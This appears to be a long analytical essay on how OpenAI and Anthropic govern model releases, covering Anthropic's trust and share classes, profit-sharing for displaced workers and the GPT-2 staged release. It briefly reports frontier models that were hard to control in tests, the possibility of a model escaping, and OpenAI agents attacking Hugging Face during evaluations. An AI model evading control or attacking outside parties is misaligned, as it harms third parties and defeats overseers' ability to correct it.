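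This gap will matter more if companies stop releasing their best models. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios (2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Those models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to control in tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

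Anthropic's point applies to OpenAI's committee. Not releasing a model protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but the model could still escape, and the company could still use it to build later models. If OpenAI never proposed to release the model, the committee might never have a formal occasion to review it.

To oversee this earlier work, the committee would need to approve the riskiest training runs and evaluations in advance and receive incident reports directly from the staff who handle them. It would also need its own technical staff, since its members are part-time directors. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company "ensures safety" and that the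 nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. Yet the memorandum requires the company to lend the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

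## How does Anthropic's trust respond to extreme events?

The main power of the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to elect most of the company's directors, who oversee the managers who decide about models. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees usually cannot halt the release of a model, so to deal with an extreme event they generally have to choose the right directors before it happens.

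### Why Anthropic designed the trust for rare events

Anthropic expects profit and public benefit to usually align, because its safety research requires expensive frontier models and it can influence rivals only if it is a serious competitor.

Anthropic's trust is meant for exceptional cases, such as when the company might have to choose between reaching the market first and protecting a model well enough to stop a foreign government from stealing it. Shareholders would pay for the protection, but other people would suffer most of the damage from a theft.

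This reasoning partly answers the objection that special boards will be too cautious, since the trustees leave ordinary business alone. But it assumes that someone will recognise an extreme event in time. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before their agents attacked Hugging Face but let the evaluations continue. A disaster could also result from many ordinary decisions. If Anthropic hands slightly more of its research to its models every month, the change may never look extreme in any one month.

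### How the trust gained the right to elect a majority

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for a 2021 funding round. In 2023 it created the present trust and gave it a new class of stock, Class T, which carries the power to elect and remove certain directors. The trust and the company share the purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

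The trust's power grew in stages. Morley and colleagues explained that the trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow. The delay also gave Anthropic time to fix mistakes in what it openly called an experiment. The board now has seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the trust has had the right to elect directors to four of them since February 2026, although one of the four needs additional approval.

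Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now appoint their successors by majority vote, after giving advance notice to a committee of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and hold no equity in the company.

Trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. The two examples loops gives are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Notice doesn't give trustees a veto, so those who objected would have to persuade or replace the directors. For the most part, the trust can block important decisions only through the directors it elects, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, described it as able to block them.

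Under the 2023 agreement, trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. This right looks broader than the one OpenAI gives the chair of its safety committee, who is entitled to what the company's directors receive. But trustees have to know a problem exists before they can ask about it.

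### Who decides whether to release a model

In its October filing, Anthropic expressly denied the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes how Anthropic decides whether to release a model. A team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final judgement on the company's risk assessments and on its plans for developing or deploying the model. They can delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. A committee of the board helps oversee safety and security.

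The trustees do have a veto in one situation. Anthropic sometimes has to justify its plans in a Risk Report. If that justification relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk other companies' AI already poses, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

A veto makes sense here, because a careful company could use the argument to excuse doing almost anything its least careful rival does. But someone has to judge how heavily a report relies on the argument, and managers who want to proceed have a reason to understate that reliance. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the approvals before it acts. The requirement also comes from Anthropic's own safety policy, which is easier to change than its charter.

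In any other case, a trustee who thought a model was unsafe could ask to see the test results and appeal to the directors. If the directors refused to stop the release, the trustees could replace them, but probably not in time. One of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not filled the seat by 7 October. They would presumably hurry in an emergency, but they would have only days to find qualified people willing to join and to overrule the chief executive.

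The threat of removing directors may matter more than actually removing them. Anthropic calls the trust "a different kind of stockholder" because directors who want to keep their seats must satisfy people who gain nothing from the share price. Even a small change in directors' priorities could matter, as the hypothetical release decision showed. The best argument for the trust is that it changes whom directors answer to, which a public benefit charter alone does not do.

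### What changed with the flotation

Investors had little reliable information about the trust until shortly before they could buy shares. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The filing also set out five classes of stock, which separate economic rights from voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
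| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds the single share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The trust, which holds the single share | Elects and removes a majority of directors, but has no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

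Shareholders decide most matters by general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' share therefore gives them control over those three seats. The trust kept the right to four seats that it had held before the company went public.

The founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast the Class F vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once the number of founders still at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

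Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic defends its version by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Unlike the trustees, the seven have a financial interest in the company, though they may still be well equipped for that role. According to the October filing, each owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. They have pledged to give most of their equity away.

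### Who would win a dispute over a director?

The result depends on which seat the director holds. In these examples all four trustees agree with each other.

| Dispute | Likely winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The founders and the public shareholders want to remove a director whom the trust elected, but the trustees refuse | The trustees | The general vote does not cover the trust's seats |
| The trustees and the public shareholders want to remove Dario Amodei from the board, but the founders refuse | The founders | 50.1% beats 49.9%, and the trust's share does not count |
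| The public shareholders want to remove a director from one of the other three seats, and no four founders agree on how to vote | The public shareholders | The founders' share follows the split among Class A votes |

Even if the trustees lost the vote about Amodei's seat, four directors chosen by the trust could still dismiss him as chief executive, since a board has that power. He would remain a director. Dismissal is the trust's most powerful response to a chief executive who ignored a serious danger.

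The trust's majority on the board depends on all four of its seats being full. Its directors became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Kreps's resignation in May left three of them and three others. Under the charter in force before the flotation, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, he and the two other directors outside the trust's control could therefore have won any ordinary vote that split the board between the two groups. The trustees could have restored the majority by filling the seat, so the structure's design was not at fault, but a trust meant for sudden dangers should not go without its majority for months.

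Anthropic's employees could also decide a fight over the chief executive by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, and Anthropic's share structure does not prevent this.

### Who could change the trust itself?

Under the 2023 rules, once the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and stockholders could amend the trust by agreement. Otherwise, only the stockholders' failsafe could change it, and this required a supermajority that rose as the trust gained power. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, one version of the threshold had reached 85% of voting power by November 2025.

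Critics focused on this failsafe. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust under rules Anthropic had not published. In June 2026, Fortune described a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but made a similar point about investors' power to terminate the trust.

Anthropic's public offering largely removed the danger from outside investors acting alone. All Class A shares carry 49.9% of the general vote, so public shareholders cannot reach a supermajority without the founders. Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the offering, hold shares with no general vote.

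The founders could not reach an 85% threshold alone either. If that threshold applied to today's general vote, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which they hold themselves.

The new rules make the employees another possible ally for the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the two groups can together overrule the trust. If the public shareholders wanted to weaken the trust and the founders did not, the trust would survive. If the founders wanted to weaken it and the trustees resisted, the employees could decide the outcome. If the trustees wanted more power, the 2023 rules would still have required them to persuade the stockholders, among whom the founders now have a majority.

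It is hard to predict which side employees would take. Many own stock and would lose money if the trust's directors held back a profitable model. But Axios reported in November that many Anthropic employees doubt whether the company can safely release its strongest internal models, and those employees might defend the trust. An employee vote is a better safeguard than an investor vote if employees understand the danger and will accept a personal loss to avoid it, but it is a poor substitute for trustees with no financial stake in the decision.

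The flotation also left a gap in enforcement. If a trustee neglects the trust's purpose, the parties best placed to sue are the other trustees and Anthropic, the company the trustee is supposed to check. Under the filed agreement, the founders' company can also sue, but a member of the public cannot. Outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit, so nobody who first bought shares in the flotation could qualify before November 2027.

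### Whom the trustees have chosen

In October 2026 three directors held the trust's seats, according to loops: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the most regulated industries. That experience is relevant because drug companies regularly spend years testing products before they can sell them. But none of the three is known as a specialist in AI safety, and they depend heavily on managers for technical advice, even though they may have to overrule those managers' judgement.

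Of the five people who became the first trustees in 2023, only Neil Buddy Shah was still there in October 2026. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust. The first five also included Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic announced in January 2026, was no longer a trustee by October. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, with one place vacant.

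Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like a governance body and not an AI safety body, which is a fair description of this group. Christiano, the founding trustee with the deepest background in alignment, now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

A defender could reply that trustees need to be good at choosing directors and resisting pressure, while technical staff test the models. Bernanke's record supports this reply, because he led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced his appointment. Stubbs also advises the American government on national security as a member of JASON, a group of scientists. But at the Federal Reserve, Bernanke had many economists to analyse what banks were doing. The trustees' right to request resources from Anthropic would help only if they used it to get technical advice independent of the managers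 they were checking.

In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the IPO to put more pressure on this unusual structure. Little in the trust's known record shows how it will cope. Its trustees have elected directors, appointed new trustees and written a closing commentary for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Anthropic plans to publish that report annually, more often than Delaware law requires, and makes it available to the public as well as stockholders.

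None of those actions is known to have lost Anthropic a sale or delayed a model. There is no public example of the trust removing a director, or of its directors outvoting the founders over safety. By contrast, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee has testified that the committee formally requested two delays. Anthropic's trustees may have influenced decisions privately, and a director who fears removal may behave well without being threatened. But Anthropic still has not publicly shown that the trust can do anything stockholders dislike, as AI Lab Watch complained.

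## Does the fear of mass unemployment justify profit caps and public benefit funds?

A safe AI model can still put people out of work, and a board's power to hold back dangerous models does little to help them. The employer gets a useful product and the developer makes money, but a worker who had no part in the sale loses an income. Measures aimed at this harm therefore share out money instead of blocking releases. OpenAI capped its investors' profits until 2025, and its nonprofit now owns about a quarter of the company. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a fund.

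### How AI could take both wages and bargaining power

In the threat model, AI becomes able to do most paid work for less than people charge. Employers buy AI instead of hiring, and money that used to go to wages goes to the owners of AI companies, chips and data centres. Only people who own shares in those businesses get some of it back. People who have only their work to sell also lose bargaining power, because an employer who no longer needs them has no reason to fear a strike or a resignation.

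Suppose, with invented figures, that an economy produces $100 a year, of which workers get $60 and owners $40. AI then raises output by 50% to $150, but wages fall by 25% to $45 and owners get $105. Owners could make up the workers' whole loss by giving them $15, a seventh of the owners' new income, and still have more than twice as much as before. But workers would no longer have the means to insist on that payment.

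In a milder version of the fear, people lose their jobs but find others, perhaps after retraining and at lower pay. They would need temporary help, whereas people would need a permanent source of income if the demand for labour fell permanently.

### Is it happening yet?

In the United States, the most worrying signs are in hiring. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, compared white-collar employment with its growth trend from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that they found about 31.9 million jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million expected from that trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers mostly never hired the missing workers.

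They also caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, because AI can hardly have caused the start of the decline in April 2023, when GPT-4 was a month old and few offices had reorganised their work around AI. The evidence on entry-level jobs points more directly to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but the share barely changed across the whole economy.

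Young graduates' advantage over high school graduates in avoiding unemployment has shrunk to its smallest since the late 1970s, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study by Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak, summarised by the education advocacy group All4Ed (2026). Cline and Kaymak attribute this mainly to a decades-long fall in the rate at which graduates find jobs, which began before both the pandemic and AI. Their study came out in November 2025, so it can't settle whether the much more capable models of 2026 are affecting graduates' job prospects.

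Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, reports a separate Burning Glass analysis suggesting that workers without degrees may have their best job market in years. That is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in the demand for labour.

The consultancy McKinsey expects disruption but not mass unemployment. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But roughly 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, so the people who most need new jobs may have the least money to train for them.

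The evidence so far fits a harder job market for people starting office careers better than it fits mass unemployment. A company doesn't need to wait for stronger evidence before promising to share an enormous profit, because the promise costs little if the profit never arrives.

### OpenAI's capped profit

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

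Under the cap, an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the investment returned $800 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it returned $10 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $9 billion. The cap would therefore do nothing for the public if OpenAI was merely a great success, but it would matter if AI made the company so rich that its owners collected much of what workers used to earn.

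OpenAI dropped the cap in its October 2025 restructuring and issued ordinary shares, which investors had been asking for. Altman had told employees that May that the cap made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not when there are many strong competitors. This reason is weaker than it looks, because if competition keeps profits down, nobody reaches the cap and it costs investors nothing. Investors who wanted it gone presumably saw some chance of reaching it, although those capped at lower multiples of their investment had more reason to worry.

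In exchange, the nonprofit got a stake that also pays out in ordinary outcomes. Suppose it had been entitled to 26% of the returns on that $10 million investment, the same proportion as its present stake in the company. It would have received more than under the cap if the investment returned less than about $1.35 billion, and less above that amount. At $10 billion, it would have received $2.6 billion instead of $9 billion. The nonprofit also holds rights to further shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which restores some of what it gave up, but it would still receive less than under the cap in the extreme case that worries people most.

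### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a promise that any AI developer could make, whatever its legal form. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, O'Keefe described it as a contract to donate part of any windfall profits to causes that benefit everyone. O'Keefe puts the threshold for a windfall at annual profits above 1% of the world's GDP, or on the order of trillions of dollars.

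The proposal includes an illustrative schedule, which works like income tax brackets. Each rate applies only to the slice of profit within its bracket.

| Annual profit as a share of world GDP | Share of that slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world GDP is roughly $100 trillion, a company that makes $2 trillion in profit in a year owes nothing on the first $100 billion, 1% of the next $900 billion ($9 billion), and 20% of the last $1 trillion ($200 billion). The total is $209 billion, which is about 10% of its profit, or $26 for each of eight billion people.

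The result depends heavily on one company earning all the profit. If ten companies earned $200 billion each, the total would still be $2 trillion, and workers who had lost their jobs would be no better off. But each company would owe only $1 billion, so the public would get $10 billion instead of $209 billion.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* makes a related complaint that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. The Project would rather prevent that concentration. Its criticism is fair if the clause is the whole plan. As insurance against one very unlikely outcome, though, the clause has the advantage that a company can sign it while no one knows which company will win and the expected cost is small. Persuading a company to sign will be much harder once it is earning trillions.

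### The richest charity in the United States

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held.

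That ratio is a little unfair to the Foundation, which acquired its stake in the last weeks of October and can't easily turn shares in a private company into cash. Its grantmaking has since sped up. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of a *New York Times* article, the Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to December 2026 and paid out several hundred million.

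In October 2025, the Foundation also announced a commitment to spend $25 billion, starting with health (including cures for diseases) and protection against AI's risks. At $1 billion every eight months, it would take almost 17 years to approve the full amount. Both causes may be excellent uses of the money, but neither replaces lost wages. The Foundation's directors can also choose to pay for help with jobs.

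### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic connects its fund to jobs more explicitly. It announced the fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), eight days before it filed to sell shares to the public. It says the fund could, for example, address the instability that AI could cause for workers, and that it might make direct payments to particular groups of people.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg. They are worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83, which Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the offering closed. Each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline, the board can choose whether to give the Fund another 2% of the company's shares. If it did so after the first such rise, the Fund would hold 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, and its stake would be worth 2.1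 times what it was at the baseline.

The seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares. Each holds about 240 million shares, so this would come to roughly $112 billion at the offer price, considerably more than the Fund. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), the company says the Fund and all earlier pledges together amount to about 20% of its shares.

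Anthropic set the Fund up as a wholly owned limited liability company rather than a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, which might help if the Fund wants to pay individuals quickly. This structure also means that nobody outside Anthropic benefits from the shares until the subsidiary gives something away. Anthropic rules out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund or who would receive its money.

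### Who decides, and can a displaced worker claim anything?

| Device | Who decides where the money goes | Claim of a worker who loses a job to AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capped profit, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's board | None |
| Windfall Clause | Whoever the contract names | None, unless the contract creates one |
| OpenAI Foundation's shareholding | The Foundation's board | None |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, which owns it | None |
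| Anthropic founders' pledges | Each founder | None |
| Income paid from taxes | Legislators | A legal right, if the law creates one |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised anything to any particular worker. A worker who thinks the OpenAI Foundation should spend more on the unemployed can write to its directors or complain to an attorney general, while a worker with a similar complaint about Anthropic can only write to the company.

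Elon Musk has been more specific about who would benefit. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports his promise to give one share of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to every child in America in 2027. Each child would own the share and could keep or sell it, but an unemployed adult without children would get nothing.

The sums are also modest compared with the problem. The Foundation's holdings and Anthropic's Fund total about $237 billion. If both organisations sold everything at full price and spent the money only on the 11 million workers who McKinsey thinks may need new occupations, each worker would get a single payment of around $21,500. That would pay for a good deal of retraining but would not replace a career's wages.

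### Sharing profits without sharing control

None of this requires a special board, because a claim on profits can pay unemployed workers just as well whether or not its holder appoints the directors. The shares in Anthropic's Fund carry no general vote, and Musk's promise would leave him in charge of SpaceX. Anthropic's founders keep their controlling vote even if they give away nearly all their shares. Under the plan that OpenAI abandoned in 2025, the nonprofit would have kept valuable shares while losing control of the company.

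The main reply is that the people who control a company can break or rewrite its financial promises. A company that pledges a share of its profits can issue new shares, hold back dividends or change the terms when the pledge becomes expensive. OpenAI's profit cap seems to prove this, because the company removed it after becoming very valuable.

But OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company when the profit cap was removed, and it agreed to the change, so its control did not protect the public's claim to profits above the cap. The nonprofit probably negotiated better terms because two attorneys general could object if it gave up too much. Similar outside enforcement would also strengthen a profit-sharing contract at an ordinary company. Anthropic's Fund lacks it, since the company's board controls the Fund and decides whether it grows.

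Another argument for control is that money is a poor substitute for work. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, who wants governments to protect full employment instead of relying on cash payments. Sperling would use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because tight job markets let workers demand better pay and conditions. Cash payments from a fund would not restore that bargaining power.

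A controlling nonprofit could go further than a shareholder and tell the company to build tools that help workers instead of replacing them, or to sell new systems gradually so that people have time to retrain. But employers who want to cut their wage bill could switch to a rival, so one developer's restraint would not protect many jobs in the crowded market that Altman described.

### A charity that gains from rapid growth

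Holding shares also gives a charity a reason to want the company to grow fast. Suppose OpenAI's safety committee is considering a delay that would reduce the company's value by 1%. The Foundation's equity would fall by $1.4 billion, more than thirty times what it gave away in 2025. Its directors have no personal right to that money, but they might still think about the hospitals and laboratories it could fund. Using shares to compensate people for AI's economic effects therefore weakens safety oversight.

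Anthropic keeps the two further apart, since its trustees hold no equity and don't run the Fund. But the Fund still gives the directors a public-spirited reason to favour growth, because they can add to it only when the company's value rises.

One argument for holding shares in AI companies is that they pay the most when workers most need money. If AI takes over a large part of the economy, wages fall while those shares rise sharply. A charity that sold its shares and bought government bonds would worry less about OpenAI's growth, but it would have much less to give away in that future. Holding shares as insurance is worthwhile only if the owner then pays the people who have lost their wages, and nothing obliges either company's fund to do that.

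Shares in many AI companies would provide the same insurance without tying the owner to one company's success. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund that would hold stock in AI companies. Such a fund would spread the gains more widely, but it would also give the government a financial interest in the industry it is supposed to regulate.

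### Would taxes do it better?

A voluntary promise covers only the companies that make it, while a tax covers every company within its scope, including those that would not make one. In the earlier example, ten companies that earned $200 billion each would owe a total of $10 billion under the Windfall Clause. A 10% tax on their profits would raise $200 billion, and it would raise the same amount if one company earned the whole $2 trillion. Legislators could also give displaced workers a right to the money, so that they would not have to rely on grants.

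Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, largely accepts this. In an essay in June 2026, he proposed collecting better data on job losses and giving employers incentives to keep people on. If demand for labour fell more permanently, he would add something like a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Huamani reports that he would fund it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. Anthropic, which has a public benefit charter, contributed $200 million for research the day the essay came out, including trials of policies it finds promising, but Amodei evidently doesn't think companies' generosity will be enough.

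Taxes have weaknesses too. Companies can move profits to countries that tax them lightly, and they can lobby against the tax. A national government will also spend most of the proceeds at home, even though an American model may replace workers in Manila or Nairobi. Anthropic's Fund and the OpenAI Foundation can pay people anywhere, and they can start before a legislature passes a tax. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work also applies to taxes.

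These are good reasons to have the funds in addition to a tax, but the funds become harmful if politicians treat them as a reason not to pass one. In the same week as Amodei's essay, President Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, and that he thought they would do it. A company that gives back voluntarily chooses the amount, the recipients and the date, and can stop giving.

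## Does the fear of misinformation justify special control over releases?

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a language model called GPT-2. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and fill social media with abuse. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. It created its for-profit arm the following month and released the full model that November. Withholding the model looks like the act of a mission-led laboratory putting the public first, but whether it supports special control over releases depends on what kind of misinformation people fear.

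### Three different fears

One fear is that people will use AI to produce false content cheaply and in bulk. During the American debate over net neutrality, someone posted large numbers of fake comments, which were detectable because they all had almost the same format. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* warned that a language model could make every comment different at almost no cost. A developer can decide whether to let people download its model, what the model refuses to write, and which customers to ban.

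Another fear is that chatbots will tailor persuasion to individuals. A chatbot can find out what someone believes and adjust its arguments during the conversation. The developer decides how to train it, what it remembers about its users, and whether it may campaign for a candidate.

The last is a general loss of trust in evidence. Once people know that anyone can fake a photograph, they can dismiss a real one, as Donald Trump did in August 2024 when he falsely claimed that a picture of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. A developer can label its model's output or publish a tool that detects it. Withholding one model does very little to prevent such claims, because people can make them whether or not anyone used AI.

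### How OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI tied its decision to its Charter, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff for *Artefacts of Intelligence* about how they decided to limit a model's release. One remembered generating fake news about Brexit in an airport and being alarmed at how good it was. Staff also had a symbolic motive, since they expected much more dangerous models within years and wanted researchers to get used to holding work back. They also thought Google was about to publish something similar without such caution.

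OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It released the smallest first.

| 2019 | OpenAI releases | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | A Seattle team announces Grover, a model built to write fake news, and holds back the largest version |
| August | 774 million | Two graduate students at Brown University publish a copy of the full-size GPT-2 |
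| September | Nothing | Salesforce publishes a slightly larger model; the Seattle team releases the largest Grover |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | |

Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI monitored forums where people organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that some people there discussed misusing the model, but OpenAI saw no significant steps towards doing it. This is reassuring about amateurs and spammers, but it is little evidence about state-backed groups, which OpenAI could hardly observe and which Solaiman and colleagues thought most likely to have the means and motive.

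Outside researchers also tested GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, people surveyed by a Cornell team gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

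OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which it considered too low to rely on alone. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch 95 machine-written posts but also flag 495 posts by real people, so most of the posts it flagged would be human-written.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. It delayed malicious users' ability to download a comparable model by four to seven months. The delay depended partly on the goodwill of students. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied GPT-2 and planned to publish his copy. OpenAI's staff spent an hour explaining the dangers and failed to change his mind. A researcher at another organisation persuaded him not to publish by arguing that GPT-2 itself hardly mattered,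 but that a habit of respecting other people's caution would matter later. Leahy gave up little, because his copy turned out weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released, as *The Hacker Learns to Trust* notes.

Leahy and the Brown students used free computing power from Google. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that Google wanted to show off its chips.

### Did the mission make the difference?

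GPT-2 is a poor example of a laboratory without ordinary shareholders giving up publicity and profit to protect the public. OpenAI gave up little profit, since it was not selling the model, and it gained publicity. GPT-2 "catapulted" OpenAI into the public eye, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), and some researchers called the episode a stunt. Shevlane points out that this charge is hard to escape, because anyone who warns that their model is dangerously new is also claiming credit for a breakthrough. OpenAI did give up some scientific goodwill, and its staff told Shevlane they had expected a bad reaction.

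Ordinary companies also showed restraint. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 waited for OpenAI before releasing their own large models, although AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated. Nvidia withheld a bigger model, and one of Shevlane's interviewees at OpenAI attributed this to fear of bad publicity. Google, Microsoft and Facebook each quietly withheld models because of the risks. OpenAI's example probably influenced some of these decisions, so a mission-led laboratory may have helped to set a norm. But companies with ordinary owners could follow that norm when they had little to lose by doing so.

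The Gradient's essay defended OpenAI, but it argued that some organisation will eventually do anything that is profitable and legal, and that only laws can prevent this. It did not conclude that the world needed more laboratories like OpenAI.

In a later blog post, OpenAI portrayed its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" based on a mistaken belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, replied that no such belief was involved and that releasing the model in steps had been sensible. He worried that OpenAI was setting a burden of proof under which staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a release.

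### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four severe risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models that act autonomously. It defined the Critical level for persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that still rated High on any of the four risks after safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's text as Medium for persuasion, only just above Low.

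OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, weeks after the argument with Brundage. Under the revised framework, it tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would rely instead on its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into covert influence campaigns.

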